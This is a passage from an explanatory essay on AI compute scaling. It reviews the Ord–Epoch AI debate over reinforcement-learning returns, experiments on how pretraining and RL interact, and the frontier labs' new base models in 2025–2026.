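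In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied to Ord, advising readers to take his figure of 10,000 "with a grain of salt". It objected partly to how Ord reads the charts, since they have few RL data points and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Its more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one set of experiments, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show what OpenAI would get. But if OpenAI doubled its RL slope, RL would scale as well as inference in Ord's comparison, and the figure would fall from 10,000 to 100.

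Epoch AI thinks some improvement of this kind has probably happened already. When RL was a small part of training costs, OpenAI had little reason to use it efficiently, and since then labs have built better and more varied tasks. A reader of Ord's essay similarly argued that while RL compute was almost free, labs increased it faster than they added good problems, so the early curves may partly reflect models overfitting to too few problems. As compute becomes expensive, labs should spend more on problems, and the slope should move towards that of pretraining. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither includes a measured slope for a frontier model.

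### From exam scores to a GPT-level gain

Ord compares RL with pretraining using what he calls a GPT-level gain, the improvement from each GPT model to the next between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Each of these jumps took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. To convert this to inference, he relies on two earlier estimates, one that Andy Jones made from board games in 2021 and one that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI made in 2023. In both, 100 times as much training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, a GPT-level gain would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

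If the returns are logarithmic throughout, the three exchange rates fit into one formula:

gain in GPT levels = ½ log₁₀ P + ⅓ log₁₀ I + ⅙ log₁₀ R,

where P, I and R are the factors by which a lab multiplies pretraining, inference and RL. Ten times the pretraining gives half a GPT level, ten times the inference a third, and ten times the RL a sixth.

Ord estimates that labs had increased RL compute about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute, because RL had used so little to begin with. Another millionfold increase would start from parity with pretraining, so it would multiply total training compute by about a million. He calculates that such an increase for Grok 4 would require xAI to replace each GPU in its 200,000-GPU data centre with five data centres of the same size, then run them on five years of the world's electricity.

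The millionfold figure, which Ord calls an educated guess, is the least secure number in his case. It combines two uncertain exchange rates, one between training and inference and one between inference and RL, and because both are exponents, their errors multiply. If the RL slope equaled the inference slope, a GPT-level gain would take 1,000 times the RL compute instead of 1,000,000. The reader who had questioned the information argument guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, which would mean 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute. At these lower figures, RL would still scale less efficiently than pretraining, but each tenfold increase in RL compute would yield a quarter to a third of a GPT level instead of a sixth.

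A GPT-level gain is also an awkward unit for measuring RL, because the RL slopes come from mathematics exams, while a GPT-level gain was an improvement across almost everything the models did. Ord's argument about breadth implies that a lab that spent enough on RL to match such a gain in mathematics would not get the same gain in subjects it had left out. But RL may teach some skills, such as carrying out a long programming job, that no amount of ordinary text can. A lab might then spend heavily on RL even if pretraining were the cheaper way to improve the skills that both can teach.

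### How much came from longer answers

Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain from reasoning training to the training itself and half to longer thinking. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used the same data but attributed more of the gain to longer answers. Epoch AI had measured the effect of training by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking switched off, to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it took to be the starting point. But even without thinking, the newer model wrote answers about twice as long, so Epoch AI's estimate of the effect of training included some of the effect of length.

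To separate the gains from RL from the gains from longer answers, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used and fitted a trend line. The line gives the score this newer model would get at the older model's answer length. He attributed the difference between that score and the older model's score to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
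|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. A straight trend line can't be right near 0% or 100%, and Ord says an S-shaped curve would attribute less of the gain on the practice exam to longer answers, though still much more than to RL. If Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a better base model than the earlier Sonnet's, the contribution of RL would be even smaller.

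However, the shares depend on which change comes first. Ord first adds RL at the old answer length and then makes the answers longer. In the opposite order, the older model would first get 30 times as many tokens. If it couldn't use them productively, this would add no points, and all 34 points on MATH level 5 would count as the effect of RL. Ord himself writes that RL taught the model to use long chains of reasoning productively, and he agreed with a reader who objected that RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. His claim is that a company that wants most of the benefit of RL also has to pay for longer answers.

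A company pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but it pays for longer answers on every question. In the first reasoning models, RL raised the total cost of training by something like 1%, while an answer with 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much. The figures from Epoch AI and from Denain and Wu imply that OpenAI already spent nearly four times as much on serving models as on final training runs in 2024.

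Ord's evidence covers one pair of models from one company, at the very start of reasoning training. He says it would be more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models with everything except RL held constant, but only the labs have the data to do that.

### Does the cost of long answers last?

Epoch AI accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra thinking often seems more efficient than extra RL. RL also lets models solve new tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not have solved with any amount of thinking. But those tasks tend to need more steps and therefore longer outputs, and RL does not seem to increase the number of steps a model can carry out in computing a single token.

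The disagreement is about how long the cost stays high. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a *fixed* level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

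The fall comes partly from labs distilling large models into small ones and making the software that serves them more efficient, and partly from each new generation of chips lowering the price of an operation. Labs can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. In Epoch AI's example, which uses the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If the cost fell fivefold a year, the task would still cost $2,000 after two years.

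Epoch AI gives reasons why the fall in cost might slow or be smaller than it looks. Below some size, a model may be unable to act as a capable agent, however well a lab distils it. Distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which Epoch AI uses to measure the fall in cost.

Falling costs help a customer who can wait a year for a given capability, but they only partly address Ord's question of how labs can keep improving their best models. If each year's best model needs ten times as much inference as the last, and the price of inference falls fivefold a year, the best available answer doubles in cost every year.

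In discussion with readers, Ord suggested that a consumer who pays about $1 a day might eventually pay $10. That would fund one tenfold increase in inference. After that, inference could grow only as fast as efficiency improved, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year. A GPT-level gain from inference alone requires 1,000 times as much inference, which would take about four years to reach after the price increase. At Epoch AI's rates, it would take two or three. The shorter estimate is probably too optimistic, because part of Epoch AI's cost reduction comes from models that need fewer tokens, and a lab can't count that improvement as both cheaper inference and better training. One reader thought Ord's price limit was too low because customers will pay much more for an AI that can complete a much longer task, particularly if a person would cost more.

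In a footnote in its reply, Epoch AI says that the amount of reasoning models can do in a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, appears to be growing exponentially. It does not think RL is driving this growth, and says the growth may require larger models. If so, a larger model would cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same problem, so additional pretraining could replace some of the longer thinking.

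### A larger model, more RL or longer thinking

Neither Ord nor Epoch AI works out what a lab should scale up next if Ord's ratios are right, but the calculation is simple. A lab that has reached parity might have 100 units of compute in pretraining and 100 in RL. Multiplying either one by ten would raise its total training compute from 200 units to 1,100, a factor of 5.5. The lab could instead keep training compute the same and let the model generate ten times as much reasoning before it answers.

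| Increase | Training compute | Gain in GPT levels | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining × 10 | 1,100 | 1/2 | 3.2 times |
| RL × 10 | 1,100 | 1/6 | unchanged, if answers stay the same length |
| Thinking × 10 | 200 | 1/3 | 10 times |

The figure of 3.2 assumes that the lab trains a compute-optimal model. For the same training cost, pretraining improves the model three times as much as RL does, but it also makes the model larger, so every token users generate is more expensive. RL would not change the cost per token, although models trained with more RL have tended to write longer answers.

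To match the half GPT level gained by pretraining a larger model, the lab would need 1,000 times the RL, which would raise its training compute to 100,100 units, about 500 times the present total. Alternatively, it could make the present model's answers about 32 times as long. The larger model takes 900 more units to train but uses only a tenth as much compute per answer as the longer thinking. It therefore uses less compute overall if serving the present model over its lifetime takes more than about 32 units. Repeating the same number of RL attempts on the larger model would take another 216 units and raise that threshold to about 39. Serving probably takes far more than that, since this lab would use about 750 units for it at OpenAI's 2024 ratio of serving to final training runs.

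Long thinking compares better if few questions need the improvement, because a company can reserve it for the hard ones, while a larger model uses more compute on every question. With 750 units of serving, long thinking takes less compute overall if the questions that need it account for less than about 11% of current serving compute. A lab whose users mostly ask easy questions could therefore have good reason to keep its models small, even if larger pretraining still worked as well as it used to.

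These comparisons assume that Ord's exchange rates are correct. If a better method doubled the RL slope, ten times the RL compute would add a third of a GPT level, and pretraining's advantage would shrink from 3 times to 1.5 times. The figure of half a GPT level for pretraining is just as uncertain, because it describes the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4. If the next tenfold increase in pretraining produced less than a third of the earlier gain, RL would be the better use of training compute even with Ord's low estimate of its returns.

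### Why Ord did not predict a return to pretraining

Without that qualification, Ord's ratios are a stronger argument for returning to pretraining than Epoch AI's premise was. If returns are logarithmic, a lab gains most by dividing its compute in proportion to the formula's coefficients, because an extra unit then brings the same gain wherever it is used. The ratio of pretraining to RL is 3 to 1. A lab that uses 100 units of compute for each, and whose training budget then grows fourfold to 800 units, should put 600 into pretraining and 200 into RL. Pretraining would grow sixfold, and its share of training compute would rise from 50% to 75%. If tripling either stage were equally useful, the lab should put 400 units into each, so pretraining would only quadruple and its share would stay at 50%.

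In October 2025, Ord argued instead that larger pretraining had already stalled and that RL was close to its practical limit, which left inference as the remaining form of compute scaling. He said that inference gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, so labs "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". The November paper changed this to "may be losing". He had first expected one more cheap tenfold increase in RL, but the paper allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold one.

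The claim about pretraining therefore matters more to his forecast than the RL slopes do. As one reader observed, if pretraining still scales, a lab can put its additional compute there and improve at the old rate, even if RL scales much worse. Poor returns to RL slow progress only if pretraining has stopped producing gains or has run out of data.

Ord offers much less evidence on this point than on RL. He cites press reports of disappointment inside the labs and GPT-4.5, which scaled up by a factor of ten and which OpenAI then quietly retired. He also offers an explanation that is compatible with the scaling laws. A model trained on Wikipedia and endless nursery rhymes, he told readers, would keep getting better at predicting its training text without becoming much more useful. If the leading models have already read most of the valuable text, adding text from discussion boards may have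 a similar effect. That is possible, but the allocation explanation accounts equally well for why OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 so soon, since a lab with a cheaper way to improve its models would have dropped an expensive model whether or not pretraining still worked.

By February 2026 Ord's position had moved towards a mixture of pretraining, RL and inference. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), which invited questions about the essays, he wrote on 2 February that he expected "some returning to eke what they can out of more pretraining". His reason, which also underlies Epoch AI's forecast, was that labs had turned to RL and inference while these were cheap to expand, and would spread their compute more evenly once they no longer were. The next day he gave a possible ratio of 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference, which the coefficients in the formula imply. He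 expected pretraining's share to decline as high-quality text ran out.

Ord still thought that compute scaling would contribute perhaps half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, unless a new way of using compute appeared. But he did not expect much of a slowdown in 2026. He saw room for about ten times more RL before it matched pretraining, and then for another factor of ten, because GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a run ten times larger. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He did not expect benchmarks to show the full slowdown, since labs direct their RL at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure.

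## October 2025 to October 2026: experiments on how reinforcement learning gains depend on pretraining

Ord's formula adds the gains from pretraining and RL together, so a tenfold increase in RL adds the same sixth of a GPT level to a weak base model as to a strong one. This is a simplification, and the case for new base models depends on whether better pretraining actually makes additional RL more or less productive. If it makes RL more productive, the two are complements, and a lab whose RL has stopped improving an old base model could get further gains from RL by training a new one. If better pretraining leaves less for RL to add, they are substitutes. The lab might still want a larger pretraining run as a cheaper way to improve its models, but it should expect RL to add less to the new base model than it added to the old one.

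OpenAI's charts can't show how RL gains depend on pretraining, because each chart follows one model through RL. To measure this, researchers have to run RL on several base models whose pretraining they know, and so far they have done it with models much smaller than the ones labs sell.

### The ceiling of an RL run

Before comparing base models, it helps to know what RL does to a single one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of RL compute, C:

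R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises around that point.

With R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.70, B = 1 and C_mid = 10, the scores at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute are about 0.245, 0.45, 0.655 and 0.695. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add about 20 points. The third adds only about 4 points, although it takes 900 more units of compute, compared with 90 for the second. If compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, someone who had seen only the first two increases could easily mistake the curve for a straight line.

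Khatri and colleagues used the curve to compare training methods, changing one part of a baseline recipe at a time. Some changes raised the ceiling. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision (32 bits) reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer loss functions, the formulas that turn rewards into updates, also raised it by a large margin. Larger batches and longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Other changes mainly affected speed. When the generating chips worked continuously instead of pausing for updates, the model approached nearly the same ceiling with less compute.

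This distinction weakened when the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time. Most of the altered recipes approached about the same ceiling as ScaleRL, but more slowly. Going back to the older loss function reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77 and hardly changed A. A poor recipe can evidently hold a model below the ceiling that its base model and training problems allow, but improving an already good recipe seems mostly to help the model approach its ceiling faster. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that a higher score after RL can reflect a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling, or a change in what the test measures. Outsiders who see only a lab's final scores can't tell which of these occurred.

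For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000. Its ceiling was 0.645, with an error margin of about 0.02. Fitting a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. But the S-curve holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. A lab that adds harder or more varied problems may get a new ceiling without new pretraining.

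### What a better base model could change

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout outperformed the smaller model using a sixth of the RL compute, and approached a much higher ceiling. Raising A from 0.70 to 0.80 in the invented example would have a similar effect. The new model would reach 0.695 after about 47 units of RL, compared with 1,000 for the old one.

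However, a better base model usually also starts higher, and the gain from RL is proportional to the distance between the start and the ceiling, A − R₀. The next table shows the result of 100 units of RL on four hypothetical base models, with B and C_mid unchanged.

| Base model | R₀ | A | Score after RL | Added by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Higher start, same ceiling | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
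| Start and ceiling both 0.10 higher | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Start 0.10 higher, ceiling 0.20 higher | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

All three new base models end with a higher score than the old one, so a higher score after RL isn't enough to show that pretraining and RL are complements. They are complements only if RL adds more to the new model's score than it did to the old one's, which here requires the ceiling to rise by more than the starting score. If only the starting score rises, they are substitutes. A base model that learns faster (with a lower C_mid) would also gain more from a given amount of RL, but that advantage disappears as the run nears its ceiling.

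Scout's lead could therefore mean either thing. Scout also differs from the smaller model in architecture and training data, so more pretraining compute is only one possible reason for the lead. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters as agents, using four kinds of reward. With every reward, the largest model learned faster and more steadily, and its lead grew during training. When the only reward was for completing the whole task, the smallest model showed no clear improvement in the early stages. We would expect a lead to widen during RL if pretraining and RL were complements. But the models differ in size, so comparing them can't show how more pretraining would have affected any one of them.

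### Thirty-six RL runs on chess models

The cleanest way to separate the effects of pretraining and RL is to pretrain many models on different amounts of the same kind of data, then run RL on each. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with chess, where the models can be small and a program can check every move. The training data contains no ordinary language. The models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and write each move as four of them (the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special moves).

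The researchers pretrained the models to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 chess puzzles, with examples that list several possible continuations before the chosen move, the chess equivalent of reasoning in words. Finally, in RL, the models practised on 62,300 puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. The RL algorithm was GRPO, which was also used to train DeepSeek-R1.

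The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. For RL, they chose four of these sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and, for each size, base models that had seen different numbers of tokens. That made 36 runs of 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Most runs ended long before they reached a plateau, so the researchers couldn't estimate the ceilings reliably. Instead, they fitted a straight line to each run's score against the logarithm of RL compute, because a straight line is a good approximation to the S-curve over a short stretch.

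A line has a height and a slope, and Shen and colleagues looked for properties of the base model that predict each of them. The result is a joint law for pretraining and RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20).

L is the base model's pretraining loss, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. The 20 is there because the researchers measure each line's height at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL compute.

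The height depends on the pretraining loss. The fitted function for puzzles of intermediate difficulty is f(L) = 0.031 + 130e^(−12.85L), so a fall in the loss from 0.50 to 0.47 raises the predicted score at 10²⁰ FLOP from 24% to 34%. The rank correlation between loss and score is 0.93 at small amounts of RL compute and 0.99 at large ones. At least within this range, differences between base models persist after RL, and a model's final score becomes easier to predict from its pretraining loss.

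The slope g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL adds. How it changes with pretraining determines whether pretraining and RL are complements or substitutes. The slope rises with the amount of pretraining data and, more weakly, with model size. When the researchers refitted the law leaving out one of the four model sizes each time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. A lab that increased both pretraining tokens and RL tenfold would therefore gain about 1.7 points more than the two increases would add separately. Pretraining and RL are thus complements in this experiment, though the extra gain is small compared with the 10 points from the modest fall in loss.

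Only the smallest of the four model sizes, 20 million parameters, had runs long enough to estimate the ceiling A. Across ten base models of this size, A ranged from 12% to 47%, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. All ten have the same architecture, so the differences must come from how much pretraining they had. This is much better evidence that pretraining can raise the ceiling of RL than Scout's lead is. Estimating A for the larger models would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run.

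The researchers also tested the law on runs it had not been fitted to. When they left out one run at a time, the typical error was about 1 point if they supplied the base model's measured loss, and 2 points if they used the law to estimate the loss as well. When they left out all the runs with 680 million parameters, the error was nearly 5 points. The law predicts the heights more accurately than the slopes, which are noisier, and the argument that pretraining and reinforcement learning are complements depends on the slopes.

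The easiest puzzles are an important exception. The 200- and 680-million-parameter models already scored close to perfect on them, so RL had little left to add and their slopes were small. Shen and colleagues treat this as a distortion and fit the law to harder puzzles, but for a lab the effect is real. When a better base model can already solve nearly every task in a test, more pretraining reduces what RL can contribute, and the two become substitutes. A lab that wants to know whether a new base model has restored its gains from RL should therefore look at tasks that its present models usually fail.

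The team also checked the pattern on text by pretraining a one-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical, and running RL from 14 checkpoints from that run. Checkpoints with more pretraining again reached higher scores at the same RL compute and improved faster. Because the team used only one model size, they couldn't tell from this check whether the effect of size carries over to language. They also didn't use it to work out how to divide a budget.

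### How much of the budget should go to RL

For the chess models, Shen and colleagues searched for the split of compute between pretraining and RL that gives the highest score at each total budget. They counted 6N operations per pretraining token, where N is the number of model parameters, and 10N per RL token, because the model must also generate the token and a reference copy must evaluate it, at 2N each. In the measured runs with the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the best split rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. When model size can also vary, the joint law gives a best RL share of about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is optimal and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is optimal.

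If the total budget grows a hundredfold while RL's share rises from 20% to 28%, pretraining compute still grows ninetyfold. A lab that followed the chess result would therefore use more compute for pretraining, even as pretraining's share of the budget fell.

The shares are close to the 25% that Ord's ratios imply for RL, but this may be a coincidence because the tasks and models are so different. Splits near the best one score almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the direction of the trend than for any exact percentage. There are several reasons to doubt that even the direction holds for language models.

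The joint law has no ceiling for RL. It assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, so it increasingly favours RL as budgets grow. The researchers limited their search to the range of compute they measured, but some of the smallest model's runs were already levelling off within that range.

Returns from pretraining also diminish faster in chess than in language. Shen and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to chess, and with the resulting exponents, ten times the pretraining compute removes about 44% of the reducible loss (the part above E). With the exponents they quote for language, it removes about 30%. Pretraining may therefore stay useful for longer in language models, and the best RL share may rise more slowly.

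Shen and colleagues count FLOP, but a lab may be short of chip time instead. Nesov estimates that for Grok 4, an hour of chip time yields only a quarter as many operations in RL as in pretraining. If returns are roughly logarithmic near the best split, the shares of 20% to 28% would apply to whichever resource the lab is short of. At Nesov's ratio, a lab short of chip time would give RL 20% to 28% of its hours but only 6% to 9% of its FLOP.

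Theory does not support a general rule either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a system simple enough to analyse with equations. In its version of RL, the system earns a reward only if it makes T correct decisions in a row, which happens with probability Pᵀ if each decision is correct with probability P. For six decisions, that is 1.6% when P is 0.5 and 26% when P is 0.8, so a model that starts out better gets useful feedback far more often. This is probably part of why the smallest tool-using agent learned so slowly from a reward for complete success.

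In the same model, the error that remains after unlimited RL is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so four times the data halves it. This also makes pretraining and RL complements, but partly because Patel and colleagues freeze the features learned in pretraining, so RL cannot repair them. When they optimised the division of compute, the best share for RL did not consistently rise or fall as the budget grew. It was larger when the worked examples used for fine-tuning before RL were noisier.

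A lab has to divide its compute within RL as well. A fixed RL budget allows fewer training steps on a larger base model. Pilot experiments in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compared a larger model trained briefly with a smaller one trained for longer, and the better choice depended on what the researchers measured. According to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), the best number of attempts at each problem rises with the budget and then levels off, at a point that differs with the base model, the number of problems and their difficulty. This result makes it more plausible that OpenAI would have needed to repeat its RL experiments if it had used GPT-4.5 as the base for GPT-5, as Epoch AI had suggested.

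It may even be a mistake to treat pretraining and RL as separate stages. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that some kinds of RL amount to ordinary next-token training on the model's own successful attempts, weighted by how hard the problem was. A lab can therefore mix such attempts with other text in a single training process. They tested this on reasoning puzzles, using a model with 124 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of pretraining text. They blended worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and kept them in the mixture during RL. For the same total compute, this gave higher accuracy than separate stages, and the model solved more of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts. If large labs adopted such a mixture throughout training, pretraining's share of compute would be hard to define.

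### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL mostly makes a model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, its gains are limited by the number of such tasks, and only a new base model can add more. A lab can improve an old base model further without more pretraining if RL also teaches it new abilities.

Researchers study this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. A model that solves an equation in a quarter of its attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. If RL made it succeed every time, pass@1 would quadruple, but pass@16 would rise by only about one percentage point. A rise in pass@k for large k therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

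In the chess experiments, RL raised pass@1 throughout, but for all except the smallest model, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. Shen and colleagues could see why from the probability that a model gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles, which cancelled much of the benefit.

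Results for language models are more mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran RL on 48,000 mathematics problems with two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen had rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in its pass@1024 on a set of programming contests. The effect of RL therefore depends on the base model, the training problems and the test.

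They also sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search, which is much faster.

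Sixteen answers are a small sample for concluding that this ability is new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts, and one it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise pass@k just by making rare strategies common. Their results could therefore reflect new strategies or only more frequent use of existing ones.

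The stage at which RL begins also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to checkpoints from partway through pretraining. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model's pass@k before RL still predicted its pass@k afterwards well. RL widened the range of problems the model could solve, and how much it did so depended on how far pretraining had progressed.

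If RL amplifies what a model can already do occasionally, different starting models should improve on different problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested eighteen training runs from two starting models of 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 1,532 competition problems. Runs from the same starting model largely agreed on which rarely solved problems would improve, but the correlation between the two starting models was only 0.25. So repeating RL on the same model tends to improve results on the same problems, and starting from a different model makes it possible to improve on others. The result is limited as evidence about pretraining because both models had the same pretraining. DeepSeek made one by fine-tuning the other on solutions written by R1. A lab could therefore get some of the benefit of a new starting model by fine-tuning on better worked examples, which costs far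 less than a new pretraining run.

The experiments suggest that pretraining and RL are complements on hard tasks. More pretraining widens the range of problems that a model solves at least occasionally, and RL then makes many of those solutions reliable. Low returns to RL on an old base model are therefore a reason to train a new one, provided that the old model is close to its ceiling. Scores can also flatten because the RL recipe is poor, the problems have become too easy or the model has nearly mastered the test, and more pretraining would be an expensive way to deal with any of these.

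### From small models to frontier runs

The largest chess pretraining run used less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP of a frontier model, and the billion-parameter language model used about 1/80,000. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which xAI's cluster of 200,000 older chips supplies in half an hour. A frontier base model already solves many of the problems that these small models learned to solve, so a lab is on a different part of the curve relating reinforcement learning gains to pretraining.

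Findings with a simple mechanism behind them are the most likely to carry over to frontier models. RL needs occasional successes at any scale, and a better base model achieves them on harder problems. The numbers are much less likely to carry over. Shen and colleagues say that their coefficients are not quantitative predictions for language models, and that the trend towards a larger RL share may change at larger scale. In chess, a program can check every move exactly, each puzzle has one correct solution, and skill does not depend on knowledge of the world. Much of the work that labs want from their models has none of these properties. Pretraining might matter more for that work because it supplies the knowledge, or RL might matter more because human text contains few examples of long tasks done by an agent.

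Extrapolating the RL curve is also risky. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of their runs on Qwen, then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both fits matched the early data almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions for mathematics tests held up well, but those for programming and planning were unreliable. This was a harder test than Khatri and colleagues' extrapolation because it included subjects outside the training problems, and a lab's customers also use its models for such subjects.

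Neither team's predictions went far beyond the data, though. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to twice the fitted compute for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times for Scout. A factor of two is too small to distinguish a straight line from a curve that levels off. In the invented run with a ceiling of 0.70, a straight line that follows the curve at 100 units of compute is only 0.7 points too high at 200 units. At 1,000 units it is 5.5 points too high and predicts a score of 0.75, which is above the ceiling. A lab deciding between another tenfold increase in RL and a new base model needs to know which of the two shapes its gains follow.

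## November 2025 to June 2026: the labs train new base models

While academic researchers measured how RL depends on pretraining in small models, the leading labs trained new base models. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and observers credited pretraining with much of its strength. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, and both models appear to come from new, larger pretraining runs. None of the three companies has published how much compute it used to train these models, so the evidence that pretraining grew comes from an interview with an executive, leaked memos, one research firm's reporting and the labs' prices.

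### Gemini 3 and what its pretraining explains

Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own chips, called TPUs, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. The Information reported that Gemini 3 was so good specifically because Google had improved its pretraining, and that many researchers see better pretraining as the key to generalisation, a model's ability to handle subjects outside its training data. Ord likewise sees pretraining as the source of a model's breadth.

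Google could have improved pretraining through better data or a better architecture, without using more compute. Gemini 3 is therefore reasonable evidence that improving pretraining still produced gains in late 2025, but weak evidence that Google used more compute for pretraining.

Gemini 3 Pro's gains are hard to attribute to pretraining or RL alone. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, another SemiAnalysis article, reported that Google had a nine-figure budget in 2025 to buy science and mathematics questions from data vendors. The questions were in the style of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by experts, and labs use such questions in RL. Kan and his co-authors think it is no coincidence that Gemini 3 Pro did so much better on that exam than earlier models. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also praised the model's use of tools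 and its performance on long tasks, such as running a simulated vending-machine business. Labs train those skills with RL too. Separating the effects of pretraining and RL would require testing the old base model with the new RL, which nobody outside Google can do.

### OpenAI's difficulties with pretraining

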